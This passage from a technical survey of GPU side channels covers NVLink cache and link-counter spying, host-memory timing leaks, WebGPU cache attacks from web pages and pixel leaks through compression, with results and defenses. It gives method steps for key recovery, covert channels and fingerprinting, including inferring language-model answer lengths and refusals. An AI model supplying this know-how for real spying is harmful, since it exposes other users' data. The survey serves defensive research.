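In another experiment, the victim trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer between its input and output, and the spy watched 1,024 cache sets to estimate that layer's size. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each hidden neuron needs 784 input weights.

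| Hidden neurons | Input weights | Average misses per cache set |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50,176 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 100,352 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 200,704 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 401,408 | 10,197 |

The misses rose with the number of neurons, but eight times as many neurons caused only 1.8 times as many misses, presumably because much of the training program's memory traffic has nothing to do with the hidden layer. A spy would have to record the same program with several hidden-layer sizes beforehand to interpret a miss count. The paper gives only averages, not the variation between runs, so it isn't clear how often a spy would confuse neighbouring sizes.

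Like the 2018 input-layer experiment, this one recovered a single number about a network whose general design the attacker already knew. The remote spy's trace also showed when training occurred, including each of the two epochs (complete passes through the training images) in one run.

### Measuring congestion on the link

A spy can also measure how busy the link is instead of using the cache. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) used this method to build a covert channel between two V100 GPUs and reported a rate of 33 kbit/s.

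The sender sent a 1 by copying a 1.25 MB block from the receiver's GPU to its own, and a 0 by waiting. The receiver repeatedly copied 256 bytes in the opposite direction and timed each copy, which took about 28,000 cycles when the sender was idle and 68,000 when the sender was copying. The receiver counted anything above 55,000 cycles as a 1, and four 1s in a row marked the start of a message.

In a preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported a rate of 45.5 kbit/s, with 3.22% of bits wrong over five or more runs of 10,000 bits. With those errors, the channel capacity is about 36 kbit/s. In the published abstract, they reported 33 kbit/s without an error rate.

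The channel is slow because starting a copy takes a long time. NVLink can carry 256 bytes in a tiny fraction of a microsecond, so nearly all of the 28,000 cycles must be overhead. The wires may not have been the bottleneck, because the two programs sent data in opposite directions and NVLink has separate wires for each direction. Requests and replies may have competed on the link, or the copies may have had to wait for copy engines or the driver. The cause makes little difference to the covert channel, but reserving bandwidth on the link as a defense might not remove the delay.

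For the side channel, the spy ran a small kernel that added two lists of numbers and fetched data from the other GPU. It timed this kernel repeatedly while the victim ran one of four simulations from OpenMM, a program for modelling how molecules move. The simulations produced visibly different patterns of delay. Zhang and colleagues did not train a classifier on these patterns, so there is no accuracy figure.

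### Counters that record other programs' traffic

The 2025 work took link spying further, with experiments on a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud server with eight V100s. The researchers measured known transfers between GPUs to work out the format of NVLink's packets and how the GPUs communicate. They then built attacks that used the timing of transfers and a set of performance counters.

Their timing channel carried 70.59 kbit/s with 4.78% of bits wrong, which gives a capacity of about 51 kbit/s. This is roughly twice the published rate from *Beyond the Bridge*. A 256-bit key would take about 4 milliseconds to send, and a 100 MB model about three hours.

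The counters are the more surprising source because ordinary users could still read the ones for NVLink after NVIDIA had restricted those inside the GPU to administrators. The NVLink counters also showed other programs' traffic directly, whereas the spy in the 2018 attacks had to infer the victim's activity from counters for its own kernels.

Suppose a victim splits a neural network across two GPUs, which exchange 8 MB at the end of every 10-millisecond step. A spy that reads the link's counter once a millisecond sees it rise by 8 MB at every tenth reading. These readings show how long a step takes and how much data the GPUs exchange, and the spy doesn't have to send anything over the link to get them. A spy that relies on timing has to keep sending its own transfers, and learns only that some of them took longer.

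The researchers used these leaks to identify which application a victim was running on other GPUs. They also identified which character a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program that can spread its work over several GPUs. This is closer to real spying than identifying the application, because it reveals something about the victim's own work. But like other fingerprinting attacks, it can only identify characters the attacker has already recorded.

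### Between virtual machines on Google Cloud

The leak also crossed the boundary between virtual machines on Google Cloud's V100 servers, where the researchers repeated the Blender attack. This matters more than a leak between two ordinary users' programs on one operating system, because virtual machines are supposed to keep customers apart.

A server's NVLink wiring is fixed, while a cloud company may assign the GPUs to different virtual machines. Memory protection can stop one virtual machine from reading another's data, but a hardware activity counter may combine activity from different customers. On the V100 servers, the readings available in one virtual machine evidently depended on activity in another. The spy didn't need any memory on the victim's GPU, a requirement that would normally stop the cache attack in a cloud.

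The Google Cloud result suggests that customers who don't trust each other have sometimes shared NVLink, although NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues, in its reply about Grace Hopper, that they don't. NVIDIA may intend operators to set up their servers so that such customers are kept apart.

Hiding the counters from ordinary users, or showing each virtual machine only its own traffic, would close the counter channel but would not stop timing attacks. A less precise clock would help against those, but it would have to be very coarse. In *Beyond the Bridge*, the timings for a 1 and a 0 differed by about 40,000 cycles, or at least 26 microseconds on a V100, while those for a cache hit and a miss on a remote P100 differ by only about 320 cycles.

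### Cache contents and link traffic

The methods suit different victims:

| | Remote L2 cache | Link timing | Link counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the spy needs | Memory on the victim's GPU | Transfers that compete with the victim's | Permission to read the counters |
| What the spy observes | Which cache sets the victim used, and when | When the victim's transfers cause delays | How much traffic there is, and when |
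| Can it observe a victim that uses only one GPU? | Yes | Not if the victim sends nothing over NVLink | Not if the victim sends nothing over NVLink |

A model that fits on one GPU may never use NVLink, in which case a spy on the link would see nothing. The cache attack still works because the victim's ordinary reads and writes go through its GPU's L2 cache. The cache also gives more detail, since two programs that send the same amount of data at the same times look alike on the link even if they use memory quite differently.

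If a large language model is spread over several GPUs, a spy with accurate counters could plausibly estimate the length of both the prompt and the answer from link traffic. In one common arrangement, the GPUs work on each layer together and exchange a list of numbers for every token. A model the size of Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, or 8 KB at two bytes each. A prompt of 4,000 tokens would need about 33 MB per exchange during prefill, compared with 8 KB for each new token during decode. *Spy in the GPU-box* and *Beyond the Bridge* did not test language models, and a server that processed several users' requests together would mix their traffic.

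### Newer links and switches

All these attacks used the first two generations of NVLink, on P100 and V100 GPUs. There appear to be no published results for the links between A100, H100 or Blackwell GPUs, so it isn't known whether the attacks still work on the servers that now run most large models.

The position is almost as clear for NVSwitch, a chip that connects many GPUs so that each can reach all the others. *Spy in the GPU-box* repeated its timing tests on V100 GPUs in a machine it calls a DGX-2 and found the same four groups of read times. NVIDIA's DGX-2 connects 16 GPUs through NVSwitch, but the paper says the machine had the same layout as the eight-GPU DGX-1, so it may have been a V100 version of the DGX-1, which has no switch. The paper doesn't report a covert channel or a fingerprinting test on that machine, whichever model it was.

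A switch would probably affect link attacks more than cache attacks. If the switch has enough capacity, transfers between one pair of GPUs need not delay transfers between another pair. A spy might then have to send data to or from the victim's own GPU to compete for that GPU's connection to the switch. The remote-cache attack needs only a way to reach the victim's memory, with or without a switch in between. It would work on a newer GPU if that GPU still caches remote requests in its own L2. But an H100 with 50 MB of L2 cache has about 12 times as many sets as a P100, so the spy would have to map and watch far more sets or monitor a smaller share of the cache.

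Song and colleagues measured leaks between newer GPUs that have no NVLink between them. The leaks occurred between separate Ada Lovelace GPUs and between separate Blackwell GPUs, because their traffic shared the host computer's memory system.

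## What leaks between GPUs that share only the host computer?

Two GPUs with no link between them have separate SMs, caches and device memory, so one can affect the other only through the host computer. A spy can time its own transfers to or from host memory and look for delays that a neighbour's transfers cause. Researchers have used such delays to identify neural networks in training and to estimate the length of a language model's answers. This works only while the victim is moving data between its GPU and the host, and a model that fits in GPU memory involves few such transfers once it has loaded.

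### The path to host memory

A GPU's request for host memory first crosses a PCIe link. CPUs have few PCIe connections. A high-end Intel server CPU from around 2020 had three full-width connections, while a machine-learning server might contain eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card. Manufacturers therefore add PCIe switches, which let several devices share one connection to the CPU.

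The request then reaches the input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses that devices use into physical ones and blocks access to memory a device has no permission to use. The IOMMU has its own TLB, and its page tables are in host memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues explain that some devices also store recent translations themselves. After translation, the CPU's last-level cache may handle the request. Otherwise, the request goes to the memory controller, which reads or writes the DRAM.

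How much of this path two GPUs share depends on the machine:

| Part | When two unlinked GPUs share it |
|---|---|
| PCIe switch | Both GPUs sit behind the same switch |
| IOMMU and its TLB | The machine assigns both GPUs to the same unit |
| CPU's last-level cache | Both GPUs use memory that belongs to the same CPU |
| Memory controller | Both GPUs use memory behind the same controller |

### Timing a crowded PCIe switch

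In 2021, Tan, Wan and colleagues showed in *Invisible Probe* that congestion at a PCIe switch reveals what a GPU is doing. The victim had sole use of a GTX 1080 Ti. The attacker used a network card behind the same switch. The card supported RDMA, which lets another computer read agreed parts of the server's memory without involving its CPU.

1. From another computer, the attacker asks the card to read four bytes of the server's memory.
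2. The card fetches them over the connection it shares with the GPU. If the GPU's transfers fill that connection, the request has to wait.
3. The attacker records when the reply arrives and sends the next request.

A reply took about 1.3 microseconds when the connection was otherwise idle, which allowed about 770,000 measurements a second. A reply took about 9.6 microseconds while the server copied a large array to the GPU and back.

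During training, the CPU keeps sending data to the GPU in a pattern that depends on the model. Tan and colleagues recorded 1,000 traces of ten models, from a simple regression to the image classifiers ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. A classifier trained on 85% of the traces identified the model correctly in all the rest. Most of the ten had little in common, which made them easier to tell apart than close relatives such as VGG-11 and VGG-13. The researchers also tried to recover the individual layers but couldn't tell where one layer's traffic ended and the next began.

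Other victims used the server through a remote desktop. The attack identified 96.31% of visits to 100 websites. It also detected every keystroke when a volunteer typed a 480-character article, with five false alarms from the blinking cursor. The intervals between keystrokes partly revealed the text. For about two thirds of 43 test words, the right word was among the ten most likely candidates in a 1,000-word dictionary, though the test words used only ten letters.

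These GPU attacks all took place in the laboratory because Tan and colleagues found no public cloud that rented out a suitable pair of machines. Their test on Alibaba Cloud used a solid-state drive to spy on a network card and identified 91.02% of website visits. They didn't try spying with a second GPU, but one behind the same switch would probably experience similar delays, much as MIG instances delay one another's copies on their shared PCIe connection.

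### A delay that depends on the number of pages

The channel that Song and colleagues described in November 2026 connects two GPUs without needing a shared PCIe switch. Their main test machine had two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs that shared a memory controller but not a PCIe connection or an IOMMU.

The spy reserves a buffer of pinned host memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that a device can use it. A single GPU thread then reads through the buffer. Each read supplies the address of the next, so the reads can't overlap and any delay adds to the total time.

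The delay in the spy's reads depended on the size of the region the victim wrote to, not just on how much data it wrote. When the victim wrote 4 GB/s repeatedly to one small region, the spy's reads took about as long as on an idle machine, but spreading those writes over a large region added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MB and then levelled off.

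Song and colleagues attribute this to the victim's IOMMU. Its TLB can hold the translations for a small region, but for a large one the IOMMU has to keep reading page tables from host memory, and these reads compete with the spy's. The delay disappeared when the researchers switched address translation off and returned when they switched it back on. This is good evidence that the IOMMU matters, but it doesn't prove that page-table reads are the cause, because switching translation off can also change other things, such as the physical addresses the GPUs use. The researchers couldn't repeat this test on their other two machines.

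The evidence about the memory controller is stronger. On a server with two CPUs, reads that normally took 845 nanoseconds took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller as the spy, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when it used the other controller.

Only writes from the victim's GPU to host memory had this strong effect. Reads in the other direction changed the spy's timing by less than 3 nanoseconds, however large the region was. The spy gets only a rough idea of how much memory the victim is using. A classifier choosing among five region sizes was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

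### Tens of bits per second

When a sender uses these writes to signal bits, the receiver compares the median read time in each interval with a threshold that it learns from a short series of known bits. Without this calibration, the receiver decoded the first transmission no better than chance.

| Raw rate | Wrong bits |
|---|---|
| 20 bit/s | 0 to 2% |
| 50 bit/s | 0.5% |
| 100 bit/s | About 9% |

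Doubling the sending rate from 50 to 100 bit/s raises the channel capacity only from about 48 to 56 bit/s, because the sender's own traffic slows the receiver from about 800 measurements a second to 340. That leaves about 17 measurements per bit at 20 bit/s but only three at 100 bit/s.

At 20 bit/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 13 seconds to send. A 100 MB model would take six months even at 50 bit/s, so the channel is useful only for short secrets.

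### How long was the answer?

A language model that keeps some of its weights in host memory moves data between that memory and the GPU for as long as it generates an answer. On the workstation, Song and colleagues measured about 8 GB/s of weights flowing to the GPU and about 1 GB/s of intermediate results and attention data flowing back. Since reads from host memory hardly affect the spy, the smaller flow to the host must cause most of the leak. It slowed the spy's reads by only about 6 nanoseconds, which was enough to detect when the model was working but not to count tokens.

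The signal was stronger on the two-CPU server. There the researchers recorded one run of the victim's program with known answer lengths, worked out how the duration of the delay related to the number of tokens, and used that to estimate the answer lengths in a new run. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual lengths is 1 if the estimates put the answers in exactly the right order. It was between 0.95 and 0.998 for three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), 0.997 for Mistral-7B and 0.959 for Llama-3.1-8B.

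In those tests, the researchers set the length of each answer. When Qwen2.5-14B could end its own answers, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Even with a high correlation, the spy may not know the exact number of tokens, which Gu and colleagues' attack between MIG instances usually recovered.

The figures also leave out runs in which the spy couldn't separate one answer from the next. With the three larger models, the spy separated the answers in six of nine new runs. In the other three, the spy's normal read time drifted so much that it missed answers, or it split single answers into many pieces. Requests had to be at least about two seconds apart for the spy to separate them. When the victim worked on two requests at a time, the spy detected two long periods of activity instead of 60 answers.

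The attack also needs other traffic in host memory, which makes the victim's effect large enough to detect. On an otherwise idle server, the spy detected nothing until the researchers generated extra traffic. An attacker could also generate this traffic, but an operator might notice it. The spy's timing reads alone didn't slow the victim.

### Did the model refuse?

If a model refuses requests with a short message and answers others at length, the duration also shows whether it refused. A spy could then learn that another customer had sent a prompt that the model treated as breaking its rules. The results varied widely:

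| Model | New runs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 65% and 82%; one run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | About 50% in one run; two runs failed |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | No usable difference in duration |

Guessing would give 50%. Mistral-7B refused only two of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length, so the spy could not tell the requests apart by duration. With Llama-3.1-8B, the spy failed to separate the requests in two runs and did no better than guessing in the third, even though the model's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals. The 95.5% comes from 44 prompts to the smallest model, so it is a best case.

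### Separate controllers and padded transfers

An operator can remove nearly all of the signal by putting the memory of customers who don't trust each other behind different controllers. The server must have more than one memory controller, and the operator must be able to choose which memory each customer's programs use.

A victim can also pad its transfers to always cover the same number of pages. In a test of telling a small region from a large one, padding to 256 MB reduced the spy's accuracy from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. But the language-model attacks rely on how long the transfers last, and hiding that would also require dummy transfers between answers, which Song and colleagues didn't test.

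### The CPU's last-level cache

Devices share the CPU's last-level cache as well as the memory controller, and one device's requests can displace data in that cache. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier attack, NetCAT, which ran Prime+Probe on the cache from a network card.

*GhostAccess*, a paper from the 2026 MICRO conference on computer architecture, describes an attack on a GPU through the CPU's last-level cache when the GPU uses unified memory. When the GPU needs a page outside its own memory, it reports a fault to the CPU. The driver updates the page tables, and one of the GPU's copy engines fetches the page. The GPU's traffic with the host therefore depends partly on which data the victim uses.

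A related attack works on Apple's chips, where the CPU and GPU share both DRAM and a system-level cache. *SLAC* (2026) describes how an ordinary CPU program with no access to the GPU can use Prime+Probe to learn which sets of this cache a GPU program uses. The attacker first records known workloads, then infers the secret from a trace of the victim. This method recovered a language model's input and output, and the connections in a graph processed by a neural network. A variant that fills the cache from the GPU is faster and less noisy, but requires permission to launch GPU kernels.

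The CPU's cache leaks less on a server with separate GPUs. A GPU normally handles requests for its own device memory without involving the CPU, so a spy watching the CPU's cache can observe only the victim's use of host memory.

### When does a GPU use host memory?

Loading a model onto a GPU causes a large burst of traffic. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16 GB and takes about a second to send over a 16 GB/s PCIe link. Training causes repeated traffic, because the CPU sends new examples and the program may save copies of the model during training. Much of this traffic flows towards the GPU, so a spy behind the same PCIe switch can detect it more easily than one that depends on writes to host memory.

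Inference causes heavy traffic when the model is too big for the GPU's memory. A model with 14 billion parameters of two bytes each needs 28 GB. On a GPU with 24 GB, at least 4 GB of weights have to stay in host memory, and the GPU may have to fetch them again for every token.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that the KV cache can also outgrow GPU memory. Llama-3-8B stores 128 KB of keys and values per token, so 32 users with 8,000 tokens each would need about 34 GB, twice the size of the weights. A server can move part of the cache to host memory and fetch it back later.

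But moving the KV cache doesn't always produce a usable leak. Song and colleagues tested vLLM serving a 7-billion-parameter model with LMCache, an extension that stores the KV cache in host memory. Their spy did no better than guessing, even when the server processed 48 requests at once and its writes peaked at 8.47 GB/s. The server wrote in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and was idle in between, so its average rate was low. By contrast, the attack worked well on SGLang, another serving program, when it kept weights in host memory and wrote a steady 6 GB/s. The two tests used different machines, so the traffic pattern may not be the only reason the results differed.

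In a test with artificial traffic, the researchers found no signal when the victim wrote less than about 2 GB/s on average. That threshold can't apply to every machine, because on the workstation they had detected a model that wrote only about 1 GB/s. The spy also failed to detect a 7-billion-parameter model that kept most of its weights in host memory and took 1.3 seconds per token, even though the model's average rate was similar to that of smaller models that did leak.

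The host-memory channel would have almost nothing to measure if the weights and KV cache fit on the GPU, because each decode step sends the host little more than the chosen token's ID, a few bytes. The CPU also sends commands to launch kernels, and a probe as sensitive as the one in *Invisible Probe* might conceivably detect those, but Tan and colleagues didn't test language-model inference. The barrier attack between MIG instances does work on such a model, because it detects kernel launches inside the GPU instead of transfers to the host.

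## Can a web page observe other GPU work?

A web page can observe some of the other work on a visitor's GPU. In 2024, researchers used pages to time keystrokes, recover an encryption key and identify the website open in another tab. The pages ran their code through WebGPU, a browser feature that sites can use without asking the visitor. The attacks worked much better on NVIDIA cards than on AMD ones.

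### How a page runs code on the GPU

Browsers give pages two ways to use the GPU. WebGL, the older one, is only for drawing graphics. WebGPU also lets a page run general-purpose kernels, called compute shaders. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari now all support WebGPU, according to Santos-Grueiro's *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026).

The page supplies its kernel as text in WebGPU's programming language. The browser checks that the kernel can't read memory outside the page's own buffers, translates it for the operating system's graphics software, and sends it to the GPU, where it takes turns with other programs. The check protects the contents of memory, but the kernel still uses the same L2 cache as everything else on the GPU.

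Czerny (2024) explains in *Exploiting GPU Caches from the Browser with WebGPU* that a malicious page can't look up the cache size, see the addresses of its data or directly control what leaves the cache. It also has no precise clock. Ferguson, Wilson and Naghibijouybari (2024) explain in *WebGPU-SPY* that browser makers responded to earlier attacks by making JavaScript's timer less precise, and that Chrome and Firefox also disabled WebGL's timer but later restored it in a restricted form.

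### Building a clock from threads

Giner, Czerny and colleagues, in *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser*, replaced the missing clock with a GPU thread that keeps incrementing a number in memory. A second thread reads this number before and after reading the data being timed, and the difference measures how long the read took. On an RTX 3080, 98% of reads from the L2 cache took 95 counts or fewer, while 95% of reads from device memory took at least 119.

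The researchers, most of them at Graz University of Technology, had to solve three problems:

- **Threads that run in step.** Separate kernels don't run at the same time, so both threads have to belong to one kernel. But threads in the same warp may have to wait for each other, so the researchers put each thread in its own block.
- **Separate L1 caches.** Two SMs can hold different copies of the same number. Atomic operations avoid this because they go straight to the L2 cache.
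- **The compiler.** It may replace a counting loop with the final result or drop a read whose value the kernel never uses. Atomic operations keep the counting in memory, and a condition that depends on the value keeps the read.

Giner and colleagues conclude that browsers can't prevent this clock without removing atomic operations or changing how they work, which could break ordinary programs.

### Adapting to an unknown GPU

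The attacker doesn't know which GPU a visitor has, so the page has to configure itself. It first times cache hits and misses to find a threshold between them. To find the cache size, it reads through a 10 MB array, then reads it again backwards and counts how many lines are still in the cache. If nearly all are, it tries a larger array.

The clock worked on all 11 desktop GPUs tested, two from AMD and nine from NVIDIA. The page measured the cache size correctly in every run on nine of them and in nine of ten runs on another. On the RTX 3060 Ti, which officially has 4 MB, it always measured 3 MB. The researchers suspect that part of that card's cache was missing or inaccessible.

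For Prime+Probe, the page also needs groups of 16 addresses that share a cache set. It starts with an array one and a half times the size of the cache, which gives each set about 24 candidate addresses for 16 places. It then removes addresses and checks which of the rest are still displaced. When a set is down to 17 candidates, removing one more lets the other 16 fit, and the page identifies them as a group because they all become cache hits at once.

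The page found 99% of the sets on the RTX 3080 in just under three minutes, and over 80% on six other NVIDIA cards in 2 to 12 minutes. It found only about half on the Quadro P620. The method failed on both AMD cards and on the RTX 4090, which has a 72 MB cache.

### Timing keystrokes

The keystroke attack detects the redraw after each keystroke, as the 2018 attack on Facebook's login box did, and doesn't require knowledge of the cache sets. Here, the redraw is detectable because it displaces much of the L2 cache. The page repeatedly reads a buffer that fills about 35% of the cache and records an event when, for example, fewer than half of the reads are hits. It then removes events less than 25 milliseconds apart and those that match the blinking cursor.

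Giner and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated keystrokes, spaced like real typing, with nothing else changing on the screen.

| GPU | Keystrokes detected | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Mobile | 98 | 1 | 98% |
| RTX 3080 | 96 | 8 | 94% |
| GTX 1650 | 99 | 42 | 82% |
| AMD RX 6900 XT | 99 | 490 | 29% |

The AMD result is of little use because five out of six detections were false. Cache hits and misses differ less in timing on the AMD cards, so the page probably misclassified many hits as misses. Each measurement took over 200 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 because its cache is so large, compared with less than 15 milliseconds on the other cards. That was too slow to separate fast keystrokes.

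### An AES key in six minutes

The second victim was a CUDA program that encrypted data with the table-based AES described in the first section. Its lookup tables filled 32 cache lines.

1. The attacker asks the program to encrypt specially chosen texts with a key the attacker supplies. Each text uses every table line except one. By comparing the results with those for a text that uses all 32 lines, the page learns which parts of its own buffer compete with which table line. This takes about 13 seconds.
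2. The program encrypts data with the secret key. After each encryption, the page checks which table lines the program didn't use.
3. The attacker, who can also see the encrypted output, rules out every key byte that would have required an unused line. When fewer than 2⁴⁰ keys remain, about a trillion, the attacker tries them all.

With random data, a given line goes unused in only about one encryption in 200, so the attack needs thousands of encryptions. It took an average of 9,300 on an RTX 3060 Mobile and 9,800 on an RTX 3060 Ti, about six minutes on each. It recovered the full key in all 50 runs on both cards, even though the page could monitor only about 20 of the 32 lines on average.

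The measurement is impressive, but the attack requires an unlikely situation. Someone has to keep the malicious page open on a computer whose GPU also encrypts data for others, and the attacker must be able to submit texts and see the victim's encrypted output. Czerny told the German press service idw that the attack would probably be somewhat harder in practice because a GPU runs many encryptions in parallel.

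### Sending data to a web page

In the third attack, a CUDA program without network access sends data to a page in the user's browser. The two programs start with no record of which address groups in one correspond to those in the other, so they first match up 1,024 cache sets by displacing each other's data in a pattern. This takes 14 to 28 seconds, in addition to the minutes the page needs to find the sets.

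The programs then use the sets in pairs. The sender displaces one set of a pair for a 0 and the other for a 1, and the page discards any reading in which both sets or neither changed. The sender uses all 512 pairs in parallel, so it can transmit 64 bytes every 5 milliseconds.

On the RTX 3080, the channel had a 2.2% bit error rate and a capacity of 10.9 kilobytes per second (about 87 kbit/s). At that rate, transferring a 100 MB model would take about two and a half hours. The RTX 2070 Super and RTX 3060 Ti each reached about 9 kilobytes per second. Shortening the interval to 4 milliseconds raised the RTX 3080's error rate to 16% and cut its capacity to 6 kilobytes per second.

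### Which website is in the other tab?

Ferguson and colleagues used WebGPU to spy on the browser's drawing. They worked with Intel's integrated GPUs, which are part of the processor in many laptops. In these GPUs, the two smallest caches serve only graphics, but compute kernels and graphics share the L3 cache. A page's kernel can therefore disturb and observe the data the browser uses to draw other tabs.

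The attack measures cache occupancy by running Prime+Probe on the whole cache at once, as in the earlier example of the two network layers. The page reads a buffer the size of the L3 cache and records only the total time. Its clock is a counter that 64 threads increment in a block's shared memory.

The first version used a single thread to read the buffer. One long-running kernel slowed the screen noticeably, so the researchers launched hundreds of short kernels instead, which gave 50 measurements a second. Classifiers trained on 100 popular websites had a precision of about 70%. The researchers then divided the buffer among more threads. Eight per subslice, Intel's counterpart to an SM, worked best, because additional threads interfered with each other. The change raised the rate to as many as 170 measurements a second and the precision to between 86.6% and 90.6% on three generations of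 GPU.

The researchers also added 5,000 other websites that the classifier only had to label as "not on the list", which is closer to real browsing than a test with only known sites. Precision was almost as high, at 89.8% on the newest GPU. Changing the window size had a larger effect. A classifier trained on full-screen windows was 84% accurate when the window took up 70% of the screen's width, and 78% accurate at half width.

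The attack identifies a site from how much drawing it causes, but doesn't show what is on the page. Stealing pixels requires a different leak, which comes from how GPUs compress graphics data.

### How a page differs from a cloud tenant

A cloud customer who wants to spy has to rent a virtual machine on the victim's GPU, which may take many attempts. An attacker using a web page only needs someone to visit a site, either the attacker's own or one where the attacker has inserted code. The code then runs on the same GPU that draws the visitor's desktop, so the likely victims are people at their own computers rather than companies that rent servers.

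However, the attacker has much less control. The attack ends when the visitor closes the page, and the browser decides which GPU features the page can use. Some methods, such as Kim and colleagues' measurement of time slices, don't work from JavaScript. Browser updates can also break an attack unintentionally. Giner and colleagues found that the same code could work in one version of Chrome and fail in another, perhaps because the browser compiled it differently.

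### The standard and the browser makers' replies

The WebGPU standard addresses timing attacks mainly by restricting clocks and shared memory. *WebGPU 2.5. Invalid data* (2021), a copy of an early draft, compares the risk with that of SharedArrayBuffer, a JavaScript feature that attackers had used to build counting clocks. The draft limits how a page's JavaScript threads can share GPU objects. According to the draft, only a small subset of those attacks will remain possible, but the limit doesn't affect a clock made from threads inside a single GPU kernel.

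The standard also includes optional timestamp queries, which measure how long a page's GPU commands take. Beaufort (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed that Chrome round the results to 100 microseconds and offer them only to pages isolated from other sites. Another developer objected that the standard didn't specify this isolation condition, so browsers might behave differently. In November 2023, the group behind WebGPU decided to allow timestamps on all pages, always rounded to 100 microseconds.

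That is about 400 times as long as an L2 read on an RTX 3080, so a single timestamp can't distinguish a cache hit from a miss. The counting thread can, so the limit is much less useful than it looks. Chrome's timestamps are now widely available. In August 2026, Web3D Survey's *timestamp-query on Chromium OS* recorded support in every browser it had tested on ChromeOS. Safari was slower to adopt the feature, and Wyrzykowski's (2024) request to add it, *Support optional timestamp query feature*, was still open at the end of that year. The rules may change again, because W3C plans to keep publishing WebGPU as a candidate standard without ever making it final, according to its *GPU for the Web Working Group Charter* (2025).

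Giner and colleagues wanted browsers to ask permission before a page uses the GPU, as they do for cameras and microphones. The Chromium team, which develops the software behind Chrome, rejected the proposal. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU*, the team had found that asking users to make security decisions they don't understand inconveniences them without making them safer. AMD said the researchers hadn't demonstrated an exploit against its products, and the researchers said that Mozilla and NVIDIA planned no action either.

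None of the three attacks worked well on AMD's cards, which gives its position some support. But the clock and the cache-size test did work, and the researchers had only brief remote access to the cards, so a better attack may be possible. Giner told SecurityWeek that the attacks were not "extremely strong" and that the main concern was how freely sites could use the GPU.

### Newer results from 2026

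Some newer work uses WebGPU to recognise a visitor's device instead of observing other programs. *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (2026) lists *AtomicIncrement* and *LockedApart* as examples. Santos-Grueiro looked for leaks about other activity and found two that pages could measure without Prime+Probe.

A web page can get evidence of other pages' GPU work from stored kernels. Compiling a kernel takes time, so the browser or driver stores the result. If a page requests a kernel and gets it unusually fast, another page has probably used the same one before. Santos-Grueiro measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new kernel takes longer than a randomly chosen stored one, where guessing would score 0.5. In Chrome on a Windows computer with an AMD GPU, the score was 0.948 between different sites and 0.958 between separate browser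 profiles. Oddly, it was close to 0.5 between two tabs of the same site. The reason isn't clear, because the experiments didn't establish which layer of software stores the kernels.

The other leak reveals whether a program outside the browser is using the GPU. On an Apple M1 computer, a page distinguished an active program from an idle one with an average F1 score of 94.6%. A classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels reached at most 69.5%. The programs were artificial workloads, and the leak revealed nothing about their data.

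Less precise clocks affected the two leaks differently. On the M1, the AUROC for stored kernels across browsers fell from 0.718 to 0.512 when the page could time events only by screen refreshes. But in a repeat of the activity test, timing by screen refreshes gave an F1 score of 93.1%, compared with 78.6% for the precise JavaScript timer. Coarser clocks alone could therefore stop the stored-kernel leak but not the activity leak.

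Storing kernels separately for each site would be a more direct fix for the first leak. Santos-Grueiro imitated this by changing the kernels' source code slightly, which reduced the AUROC on Windows from 0.994 to 0.606. The change added about 6 milliseconds to each compilation on Windows and about half a millisecond on the M1.

Few sites seem to need the GPU as soon as they open. Santos-Grueiro's crawler loaded 7,477 popular sites and found WebGPU code or calls on 56, but none ran a kernel while loading. The crawler didn't click on anything or log in, so it would have missed games and editing tools that start later. Still, a browser permission prompt before running a kernel wouldn't have interrupted any of these page loads.

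## How does GPU data compression reveal pixels?

A GPU compresses the images it works on to reduce memory traffic, and how much an image shrinks depends on what it shows. An attacker can use this to read another program's display one pixel at a time by turning each pixel into a large pattern that compresses well or badly depending on the pixel's colour. In 2023, researchers used this method from a web page in Chrome to recover a visitor's Wikipedia username. In 2025, an Android app based on the same idea read login codes before they expired.

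### Compression that no program asks for

Game developers often store images in compressed formats that lose some detail. They choose these formats image by image, because the loss would be too visible in some images. Modern GPUs also compress images automatically, so this compression has to be lossless. *GPU.zip* (2024), by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, lists public descriptions of such schemes from AMD, Apple, Arm, Imagination, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The vendors keep the algorithms secret.

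GPUs compress image data so that they transfer fewer cache lines when they read or write a compressed block. This doesn't save space, because the GPU still reserves the full space for each image, plus a little more to record which blocks it has compressed.

The researchers worked out how Intel's 8th to 10th generation integrated GPUs compress pixel data. A block of 32 pixels, in four rows of eight, takes up 128 bytes, or two cache lines, and the GPU tries to fit it into one. For red, green, blue and transparency, it stores the lowest value in the block once, and then each pixel's difference from that value. If the red values range from 100 to 107, the differences range from 0 to 7 and need 3 bits each instead of 8. After a 48-bit header, one cache line has room for 14 bits per pixel. If each pixel's four differences fit into a total of 14 bits, the GPU compresses the block. Otherwise it stores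 all 128 bytes.

### One secret pixel

Suppose an attacker can't see a pixel but can have the GPU enlarge it to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels and multiply the result by random noise. Black counts as 0 and white as 1, so a black pixel produces a black image and a white pixel leaves the noise unchanged.

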